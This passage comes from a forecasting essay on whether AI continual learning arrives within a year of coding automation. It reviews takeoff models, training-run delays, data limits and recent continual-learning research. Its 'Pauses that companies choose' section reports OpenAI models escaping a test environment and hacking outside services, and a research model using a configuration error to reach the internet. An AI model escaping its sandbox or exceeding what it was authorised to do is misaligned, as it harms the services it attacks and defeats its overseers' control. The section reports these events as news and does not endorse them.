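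Unlike most broad abilities, continual learning would also improve AI research, because even an early, limited form would help automated researchers choose better experiments. The measured trends do not include this effect because the models measured learned very little between tasks.

### Why a one-off speed-up may be enough

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden separate the size of the initial speed-up from its later growth. They imagine replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think this is probably closer to a superhuman coder than to a superhuman AI researcher, although it automates all of the research. They used surveys of researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple economic model to estimate how much faster software progress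 would immediately become. Their estimates range from 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

Whether the speed-up grows or fades depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software then supplies more than enough extra AI labour to offset the rising difficulty of the problems. Davidson and Houlden, of Forethought, give r a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance of acceleration. The AI Futures Project objects that their method leaves out growth in computing power and converts every gain into extra parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than better research taste. The two groups roughly agree about very fast outcomes, though. Forethought gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median, close to the 17% of the AI Futures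 Project's simulations with a b that low.

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They count years of overall progress at the recent pace, and attribute half of that progress to software. Because their simulation adds no chips, software has to supply all the progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. If continual learning were ten years of software research away, that would equal five years of overall progress, and the chance of finishing within a year would be between 20% and 60%. This is only a rough guide, because they don't model specific abilities or paradigm shifts.

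Their median first step, an uplift of 8, would nearly be enough even if it never grew. At that rate, the eight human-only years left in the opening case would take exactly one year, and ten would take fifteen months. Human-only years already allow for problems getting harder, so diminishing returns would not lengthen these times.

METR reaches a similar conclusion over a longer period. In its simple model, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The early 2030s could therefore bring as much progress as many years of human-only research, even without self-sustaining acceleration, though perhaps not within the twelve months after coding is automated.

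A one-off speed-up could also bring continual learning much closer, but not within a year. If humans alone would need ten more years, a constant uplift of 5 would cut that to two, so continual learning would arrive eight years earlier but still miss the forecast by a year.

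## Steps that take calendar time: training runs, data and deployment

A constant uplift of 5 shortens ten years of work to two only if every part of the work goes five times as fast, and some parts may hardly speed up. A large training run occupies its chips for months, and automating research doesn't shorten a six-month trial with real customers.

Suppose, as an illustration, that one of the ten years consists of steps that AI labour cannot shorten, and that the other nine go ten times as fast. Those nine years then take 0.9 years, for a total of 1.9. If they went a hundred times as fast, the total would be 1.09 years, and no further speedup could bring it below one year.

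More generally, research that humans alone would finish in R years takes

T = F + (R − F)/u,

where F is the length of the fixed steps in years and u is the uplift on everything else. To finish within a year, u has to be at least (R − F)/(1 − F).

| Fixed steps | Uplift needed on the rest, for 8 human-only years | Uplift needed on the rest, for 10 human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
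| 3 months | 10.3 | 13 |
| 6 months | 15 | 19 |
| 9 months | 29 | 37 |
| 12 months | No uplift is enough | No uplift is enough |

The required uplift rises by about 30% if the fixed steps take three months, and more than triples if they take nine. The fast forecast is therefore much more likely to hold with one slow step than with several in a row.

A slow step adds to the total time only if the next step has to wait for its result. Companies already work on their next model while the current one trains, so part of a training run may not delay them. Estimates of research uplift usually allow for some waiting already, so adding a step of fixed length to such an estimate can count the same delay twice.

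### Why a new algorithm needs a new model

A better training method doesn't improve existing models, including the automated researchers that discovered it, because the old method produced their weights. The company has to train a model with the new method, test it and deploy it before the discovery can speed up the next discovery.

The AI Futures Project changed its model in August 2026 to simulate the leading company's training run, so better software no longer makes the AI more capable straight away. Takeoffs in the model became "somewhat slower" as a result.

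Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, went further in his own estimates. He suspects that the model leaves out other steps in real AI research that have to happen one after another, so in a random quarter of his simulations he sets a six-month minimum on the time from AC to TED-AI. He also removes some very slow outcomes by capping the length of takeoff in most simulations, because the model doesn't include AI's effect on chip production. Continual learning could still arrive within a year under a six-month minimum. But if all six months were fixed steps, fitting ten years of human-only work into that year would require an uplift of 19 on everything else.

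How much retraining slows progress depends on how long a run takes when the speed-up begins. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) put a leading company's training run at about three months and argued that the company could shorten its runs by giving up some capability. A training method that is twice as efficient can produce a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. Davidson had estimated that software efficiency must double about five times before AI research doubles its pace. Using one more doubling to halve training time raises the number to six, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

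That assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI research becomes fully automated while runs are still long.

| Doublings of software efficiency needed to double the pace | Duration without retraining | With 30-day runs at the start | With 100-day runs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
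| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row also assumes faster progress at the start. The durations run from full automation of AI research to the point where capability in the model becomes infinite, so they are not forecasts for continual learning. But they show that retraining can double or triple the length of a takeoff if nobody has shortened training runs beforehand.

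Davidson left out improvements that need no new main training run, such as better tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and extra training on top of existing weights. Some candidate methods for continual learning, such as on-policy self-distillation, belong in this group. A new network design would need a full run, and perhaps a second one if the first revealed a flaw.

In the opening case, the work takes eight years with humans alone. With an uplift of 10 on everything except the main training runs, it takes 0.8 years if no such run is needed, 1.03 years with one three-month run, and 1.25 years with two in succession. At that speed, whether the forecast comes true could depend on whether companies can add continual learning to an existing model.

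### How the length of a cycle limits acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how much this kind of delay matters when AI keeps improving AI. His delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity, including the time to train, test and deploy the new model. In his model, a small extra gain in capability makes research more productive, which leads to further gains, but it also brings the company to harder problems sooner. The reproduction number, N, is the ratio of the first effect to the second. The extra gain grows over successive cycles if N is above 1 and dies away if N is below 1.

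The growth rate of the extra gain, λ, satisfies

λ + h = hN e^(−λτ),

where h is how quickly the problems are getting harder at the current pace of research. Speeding up research makes h larger. Dividing both sides by h shows what happens in the limit: λ/h shrinks towards zero, which leaves N e^(−λτ) = 1, or

λ = ln N / τ.

An extra gain can therefore multiply by at most N in each cycle, however fast the research goes. With N = 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most quadruple in a year. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise that limit to sixteenfold. Adding researchers or chips would raise it only if they shortened the cycle or increased N.

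This limits how quickly research can accelerate, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reaching any milestone. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from his threshold for artificial general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than one six-month delay, because research is already so fast by the first threshold. The same progress takes 72 years without AI's help. Burtsev chose the delay and the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities, so these times are not estimates. But they fit the earlier finding that continual learning's arrival depends more on how fast research is when AI takes over coding than on how quickly it accelerates afterwards.

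### Whether data would run short

The AI Futures model assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland thinks data could hold progress back either more or less than this assumes. He guesses that accounting for data would move the forecast for coding automation "a bit" later, at least where companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data, meaning examples and practice tasks that AI generates. He did not list data among his reasons for adjusting the length of takeoff.

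A shortage of data could also limit the speed of a takeoff. Models have improved partly because companies trained them on more and better data, and a company cannot increase the amount of human writing tenfold in a year. Forethought responds that software progress consists largely of getting the same capability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments does not require more data. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a possible bottleneck but cite an argument by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data.

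The quality of human data is harder to replace than its quantity. Companies can now improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, companies can't collect better demonstrations from them. AI then has to produce better demonstrations itself by thinking for longer, or build tasks that it cannot yet solve but whose answers it can check. Forethought expects both methods to work, partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It also acknowledges that models often learn less from AI-written data than from human data, and that training on AI-written data alone often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human data.

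Forethought expects the loss of human data to slow each later step by about the same proportion. In its example, one stage of progress takes six months instead of four, and the next takes a month and a half instead of one, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process, and it calls the likely slowdown "fairly minor". But a doubling would matter for a twelve-month forecast, because an advance due in eight months would arrive in sixteen.

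The limit on quality matters less for continual learning than for superintelligence, because people already learn on the job and can demonstrate it. The internet contains many finished reports, but few records that combine someone's first drafts, the criticism they received and their work six months later. Companies have some of these records in document histories and code reviews. Code reviews are especially plentiful, which is another reason to expect progress on continual learning in software before other jobs.

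Forethought argues that companies would not need such records for every occupation, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can also train a network to play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. Similarly, a method of learning from experience developed on code might work for accounting, though the model would still have to learn accounting itself.

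If so, the need for data would delay using the method more than discovering it. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need only as much experience of a job as a new employee does. Even a broad data collection programme could be fairly quick. Forethought imagines a thousand people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give over 300 years of experience for each job. To learn the habits of a single office, AI would still have to shadow the person doing the work.

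### Testing months of learning in less than months

Patel gives the example of an AI video editor that has six months to learn his preferences. A company developing such an editor would want to know much sooner whether its method worked.

Running the AI faster helps if most of the time goes to the AI's own work. In a trial with tasks that take six months at human speed, an agent working 30 times faster would finish in about six days if it never had to wait for anything. If a tenth of the six months was spent waiting for clients, colleagues or deliveries, the trial would take about 24 days. If half was spent waiting, it would take over three months, and a faster agent would barely shorten it.

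The company could also replay past work to the model. It could show the model six months of an editor's rough cuts and Patel's comments on them, in order, and see whether it predicted his later comments better than his earlier ones. This would test whether the model learns his taste, because the record already contains his comment on each cut. It would not show how he would have reacted to the model's own cuts. In a job such as sales, where each action changes what the customer does next, a replay soon stops matching what the model would have experienced.

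Another AI could simulate a colleague who reacts to the model, such as a manager who has a hundred small preferences, mentions each one once and later changes some. Such a test would show in days whether the model remembers the preferences, confuses them or loses older skills. But the simulated manager would have only the quirks that its designers, or the AI playing it, came up with. Much of what a new employee learns is things nobody thought to write down, and those are the hardest to simulate.

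Forethought suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones. For example, a method that worked on code and mathematics might be tested on learning World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a confusing government computer system. Success would be good evidence that the method would also work in an ordinary office. It would be weaker evidence that the learning lasts, because notes can pile up and old skills can fade too slowly for a short test to detect.

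Simulation could therefore eliminate most bad methods within days, leaving the rest for longer trials with real people. Those trials would not necessarily delay continual learning itself. Nine months after coding is automated, a company might finish a model that already learns as well as a person, but a six-month trial could not confirm this until after the year had ended.

### Discovery does not have to wait for adoption

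An AI company that found a way to make AI learn on the job could use the method in its own research as soon as it had been tested, before any hospital or bank adopted it. The forecast concerns what AI can do within twelve months, so slow adoption elsewhere would not refute it.

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, which they expect to happen only as fast as people and institutions change. Their precedent is electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they think safety can slow learning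 too. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gather road experience gradually because they could not put unreliable cars everywhere at once.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that are not yet capable enough. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and that AI with the same abilities could do so too. Patel thinks AI would be even easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share the skills of every other copy working there. Hiring a person also carries the risk of choosing the wrong one, whereas a company with one good AI worker could start another copy.

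Patel's reply is convincing for remote office work, where an AI could receive the same instructions and accounts as a new employee. It is less convincing for jobs that require a licence, a legally responsible person or physical equipment. Immigrant doctors, for example, often need years to qualify in a new country. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow diffusion might stop AI from replacing researchers even if it could do so at equal cost. The two sides are also partly discussing different systems. Patel is describing AI that already learns like a person, while much of the delay today comes from fitting AI that does not learn this way into jobs that require it.

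Limited access to private information could slow the spread of even an AI that learns well. Forethought reports that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on customers' data, since a model trained on one firm's methods could help its competitors. Giving each firm an exclusive version would avoid that problem, but then what the AI learned at one firm wouldn't improve it at another. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the end of a software intelligence explosion. This would add up to a year to the time needed to develop the learning method.

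### How much AI would gain from wide use

Slow adoption could also slow the research itself if early continual learning improved mainly through use, because a company with few customers would have little experience to learn from. Patel expects AI to improve mainly this way once it can do human jobs, with the developer combining what its agents learn into one model.

But he expects each additional copy to contribute less. In his December 2025 essay, he supposes the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubts the millionth would come across anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects the gains would follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in copies multiplies the total learned by the same modest factor. If that factor were 2, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply that total by 8.

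This mostly supports the fast forecast. If a thousand placements supply many of the useful lessons, a company can get those lessons from its own offices and a few willing customers, long before the technology spreads widely. The placements would have to be varied, though, since a thousand agents in an AI company would learn little about a biologist's slides.

Diminishing returns also make it less likely that the first company to develop a limited form of continual learning would gain a large lead by deploying it everywhere. Patel expects rivals to work out how it was done and copy it, as they have with earlier advances, which he sees as a reason to expect years of gradual improvement after the first version. Improvement could still be fast if AI has greatly sped up research by then, because rivals copying one another's advances can also speed up the field.

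### Pauses that companies choose

In 2026, companies also began to delay training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

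A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So AI can speed up some of the safety work that causes a delay, although people still have to decide when it is safe to continue.

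OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. Customers had to wait, but a company can still use a model internally while holding back its release.

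Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage, the main training run of its next model. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, and may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

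These pauses are short compared with the years by which forecasters disagree, but they would set research back further during a takeoff. If research were going ten times as fast as humans could manage alone, stopping all of it for six weeks would lose more progress than humans alone would make in a year. Pausing only large training runs would lose less, because researchers could go on testing ideas on small models. It could still delay an advance that needed a new main training run from month eleven to month thirteen.

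The pressure to slow down may also be greatest during the year the forecast covers. OpenAI's pauses came after capable agents got past their restrictions, and AI that can do all of a company's coding would probably be better at getting past them. Amodei wants federal law to include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a limit could apply directly to the research that is supposed to produce continual learning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Those limits would matter less for continual learning, because people can already do it.

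The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. Its forecasters had been unclear about whether they were allowing for them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August 2026, the project decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. A 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC is therefore best read as the chance if nobody deliberately slows down, and the actual chance is lower if companies or governments might intervene.

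The same forecasters, at the AI Futures Project, want governments to intervene. In *AI 2040*, a scenario they offer as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If governments imposed a similar delay after coding was automated, continual learning could miss the twelve-month deadline even if companies were technically able to meet it.

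## How far continual learning has come already

The forecast that continual learning will follow within a year of coding automation assumes that some, but not too much, of the work will remain when AI takes over the coding. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how much is left. The leading published methods fall far short of Patel's video editor, which would learn his taste over six months. But agents that keep records of their experience now learn some unfamiliar games about as quickly as good students.

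### Training on self-written data

Training a model on a new text is the obvious way to teach it the contents, and it can fail almost completely. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on short factual passages, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. Its score was 32.7% before training and 33.5% after.

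People often learn more from writing their own notes than from rereading a page. The team, based at MIT, built a system called SEAL that does something similar:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model learns the passage and the statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
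4. The system tries five lists for each passage, keeps the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

| Training material | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, without step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
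| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after two rounds of step 4 | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's own statements were slightly more useful than those of GPT-4.1. But much of the gain came from the form of the notes. When the team asked the model to rewrite each passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it answered 49.4% of the questions correctly without step 4 and 55.6% with it. Even then it got almost half the questions wrong, although the team had chosen passages that the model could fully understand when given the text.

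To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in a row and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores on these declined gradually but did not collapse. One round of step 4 took 750 trial updates, or about six hours on two H100 chips. That is little compute for research, but the method needs questions with known answers for every passage, and few workplaces supply those.

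Later work makes the forgetting look a little less serious. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching models facts in successive updates. Varied examples worked better than repetition under every training method tested. When a model stopped giving the right answer, a trace of the fact sometimes remained in its weights, so some forgotten facts may be recoverable. However, *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that updates a model by replaying its experience from use, cites evidence that larger language models forget more.

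A model can also learn skills from exercises it writes itself. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters writes short programs and predicts each program's output four times. If any prediction is wrong, the program and its true output go into the training set. Training on these programs roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam.

The experiment avoided forgetting by retraining the original model each time on the whole growing set. An earlier design that kept updating the same model gained only two to four exam questions, and the gains did not last. Retraining from the start takes more computation as the set grows, and offices have no equivalent of the program that always supplies the right answer. The experiment also showed little sign that the model was getting better at improving itself. Exercises that the improved model wrote and selected beat those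 from the original model by only 2.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

For a company with millions of users, retesting an updated model may cost more than the computing power needed to update it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts them in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without altering the released file, but a safety review of that file may reveal little about how the model behaves after it has learned. Cursor accepts the burden of retesting for its autocomplete model, but a general assistant that learned separate lessons for each customer would need far more testing.

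### Weights that change during reading

A model could also learn from a text as it reads. An ordinary transformer stores a record of every token in its input and searches the whole record for each new one, so each token costs more as the input grows. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that searches only the most recent 8,000 tokens and compresses older material into its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, it makes the update

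W_new = W_old − η × g,

where W stands for the weights that can change, η is the step size and g is the average gradient of the prediction error over those 1,000 tokens. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the model moves the other way and becomes better at predicting text like the text it has just read. An input of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Only blocks in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a frozen partner that protects knowledge from the main training.

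Researchers had tried training networks on their input before, with modest results, because the main training had prepared the networks to work with fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues made the main training resemble later use, so that the model would start with weights from which it could learn quickly. For each training text, they let the weights change as the model read, measured how well the changing model predicted the text, and adjusted the starting weights to improve its predictions.

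Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a transformer that searched the full record, and it processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. But it lost most of the details. When the team hid a long random identifier in 128,000 tokens of text, the model retrieved it 3% of the time, compared with 64% for the transformer. For a simple pass key, the figures were 6% and 99%. Training was also 3.4 times slower on short texts, which account for most of a model's training.

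This kind of memory suits Patel's example in one respect, since an editor needs a sense of his taste more than a transcript of his remarks. But the model starts each new text from the same weights, so it keeps nothing it learned from the last one. The longest inputs were also about a fortieth of the 5 million tokens an office worker might process in six months.

Google researchers have tried to make such memories last longer by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Hope, which contains a chain of memory blocks. Blocks that update often learn new material quickly but soon overwrite it, while blocks that update rarely keep what they learn for longer. If a fast block loses something, it can sometimes recover part of it from a slower one.

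Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then gave the models material on Manchu and Kalamang, one language after the other, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary model could learn either language from its input, but its performance fell sharply when it had to learn both in turn. With three extra levels of memory, Hope did almost as well on each language as the ordinary model did when it learned that language alone.

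This directly tests whether a model can learn something new without losing something old, though on only two languages. In another test, Hope maintained its performance on inputs of up to 10 million tokens, or about a year of office work at the same rate. The team had first trained Hope on tasks from that benchmark, and warns that small models can do much worse without this training. Hope's design also needs more memory than some alternatives.

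These experiments used little computing power by the standards of leading companies. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each training token, puts Tandon and colleagues' largest run at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the extra work of learning while reading. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the size Greenblatt expected soon, would use more than 300,000 times as many. A company with automated coders could therefore test many designs at this scale, but it would still have to find out which ones keep working in a model hundreds of times larger.

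### Keeping experience as text

Agents can also save their experience in files, without changing the model's weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent finishes a task and finds out only whether its answer was correct. The system then writes short lessons from the attempt, stores them and retrieves them for later tasks where they seem relevant.

Such notes can help models other than the one that wrote them. On tasks that neither model could solve alone, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes built up by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5's rose by 7 points when it read Mistral's. A company that replaces its model every few months can therefore give the same notes to the new one, which is an advantage over weight updates.

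The best way to keep experience is less clear. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden rules that agents could not work out from ordinary knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could carry records from one attempt to the next, but their weights stayed fixed.

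Summaries sometimes misled agents. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record at least preserves the evidence against a bad rule. With Kimi K3, putting the full history of earlier attempts into the input beat all the methods that extracted lessons from it, but with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods scored higher than the full history.

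Both models did better still when they worked in OpenCode, a coding tool that let them decide when to look back at earlier feedback or run a calculation. Kimi K3 also used 56% fewer input tokens this way than when it was given the full history at every step. So better software around a model can improve its learning while using fewer tokens, and an automated coder could write that software without any new theory of learning.

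### How quickly agents improve with practice

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The table gives scores on a common scale, and the change per attempt is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the attempts.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Change per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +7.3 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +5.5 |
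| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.1 |

Li and colleagues stress that the best students scored higher than any agent. But they picked those students for their high scores, whereas each agent's figure averages three separate trials. Opus 5 in Claude Code did better than the average of the top five students, so it must have outperformed the typical student by more. In the last row, the same model did not improve when it lost its records between attempts, which shows that its improvement depended on memory.

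Students still had some advantages. They varied their strategies more, and after a setback they reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Some agents also learned what had worked without learning why. When the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as when nothing changed, while Opus 5 slowed by only about a seventh.

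Leading models may also fail to explore unless told to. In *Learn from Move* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to work out how its actions affected what it saw in two simulated environments. Its success rates rose by 26 and 20 percentage points when it was told to explore first and that its view was first-person. A new employee would probably explore without being told, although the explanation of the viewpoint also helped the model.

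All of these tests are short, and longer ones can give different results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an older comparison in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for each research engineering task. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but newer ones could show the same pattern over weeks or months. *EdgeBench* (2026) tests recent models over 12 hours of work with feedback. The stronger agents protected their best solution, made one focused change at a time and undid changes that failed. Weaker ones often combined unrelated changes, so they learned less from each result.

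Video games allow longer comparisons. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the blog describes as close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

The blog argues that computation is a fairer measure than hours, and that by this measure Claude learns the game much more efficiently than the child. It estimates that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. At those rates, one second of the child's thinking takes as much computation as the model uses for 2,500 tokens, and fifty hours takes as much as 450 million tokens.

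This comparison leaves out what each player did before starting the game. By Greenblatt's figures, the model's training may have used thousands of times as much computation as the child's whole life. Its training data probably also included guides to Pokémon, one of the best-documented games. So the result is evidence that a model with enormous prior knowledge can learn well in context, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would learn an unfamiliar job. Finishing the game also doesn't show that Claude would play the next one any better.

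### Predictions that are coming due

In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able, without special training, to play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By August, the blog counted this as achieved.

It gave only a 20% chance that AI would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2, a newer strategy card game. The model could not have trained on guides and would have a similar amount of time to practise, which makes this a better test of learning. In August, AI was still well short of that level. One project, with software built for the game, won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Those agents probably had less practice than the forecast allowed, but according to the blog, more practice probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

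Patel predicted that a company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026. That prediction is easy to satisfy because it depends on what the company calls its product, and Cursor's autocomplete model already fits a generous reading. His description of late 2027, when companies would train a week's lessons into the weights after a thumbs up, will be a more useful test.

Hope and the test-time training model are early steps towards the memory breakthrough that AI 2027 places in March 2027. Both are far smaller than the fictional Agent-3, and their published tests don't involve long office or research projects. The results so far show quick progress on parts of the problem, but learning over months is still almost untested. These results are compatible both with human-level learning by the end of 2028, which one AI 2027 author gave even odds, and with Karpathy's ten-year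 estimate.

### Whether continual learning would bring AGI closer

Around the end of 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computing power on LessWrong, argued that continual learning could arrive soon without making much difference to the date of artificial general intelligence. He starts from the premise that training a model to predict text gives it broad but fairly shallow abilities, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make it superhuman, but only at the narrow skills a company has built tasks for.

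Nesov thought the models of late 2025 showed that text prediction alone would not be enough for AGI, even with the computing power of 2026, because a model trained that way would not learn well enough from its input to work around its other weaknesses. He thought AGI would need some general form of reinforcement learning, at least until the next big increase in computing power, which he expected in 2029 to 2031. A model that remembered its job could still lack this general reinforcement learning. It might become a much more useful employee and attract money for larger data centres, but still be superhuman only in areas where a company had specially trained it.

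One objection in the same discussion was that continual learning would let AI complete much longer tasks. In reply, Nesov makes an exception for AI that can set up its own reinforcement learning and add new skills automatically, because this would supply the general training he thinks is missing.

The exception covers much of what the fast forecasters expect, because automated coders would be well suited to building practice tasks for missing skills. Nesov's argument is stronger against methods that mainly store facts or preferences, as SEAL and most note files do. It is also based on models several releases older than those in Li and colleagues' tests, where agents learned hidden rules from their input quite well. Even if he is right, continual learning could arrive within a year of coding automation, though that wouldn't show that AGI would follow soon.

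### Before, shortly after or long after coding automation

Limited forms of continual learning will almost certainly come before AI takes over all coding, because agents already carry useful lessons from one attempt to the next. Human-level learning on the job could also come before then. Lifland's median for the automated coder was 2032, and Patel gave even odds of human-level learning by the same year, so someone who accepted both estimates would have no strong reason to expect one before the other.

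Automating coding may even require a good deal of continual learning. Experienced engineers remember why a program is designed the way it is and which fixes have failed, and a company that lost them would lose that knowledge. If AI needs to learn such things over months before it can replace engineers, continual learning will be largely solved by the time the automated coder arrives, before the forecast's twelve months begin.

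Human-level learning could instead arrive shortly after coding automation if notes are good enough for software work but not for the work of Patel's video editor. This is most likely if the remaining work is combining and scaling up existing methods. For human-level learning to arrive within a year at a steady research uplift of 5, no more than five human-only years of that work could remain.

A long delay is likely if methods that work at 3 or 8 billion parameters fail in much larger models, or if models keep what they learn through a few updates but lose it after thousands. Companies might also have less reason to hurry if notes and periodic retraining let AI do most profitable work, since they may prefer these to weights that change for each customer and need new safety tests every time. AI could then automate a lot of research and office work for years while still learning a new job less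 well than a person.

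## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The research uplift of 5 is a guess about what will happen once AI does all the coding. No company has reached that point, but programmers have used capable coding agents since 2025. Researchers have tried to measure how much these agents speed up programming and overall AI progress. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speedup, mostly because they measure different things.

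### Trials that take the AI away

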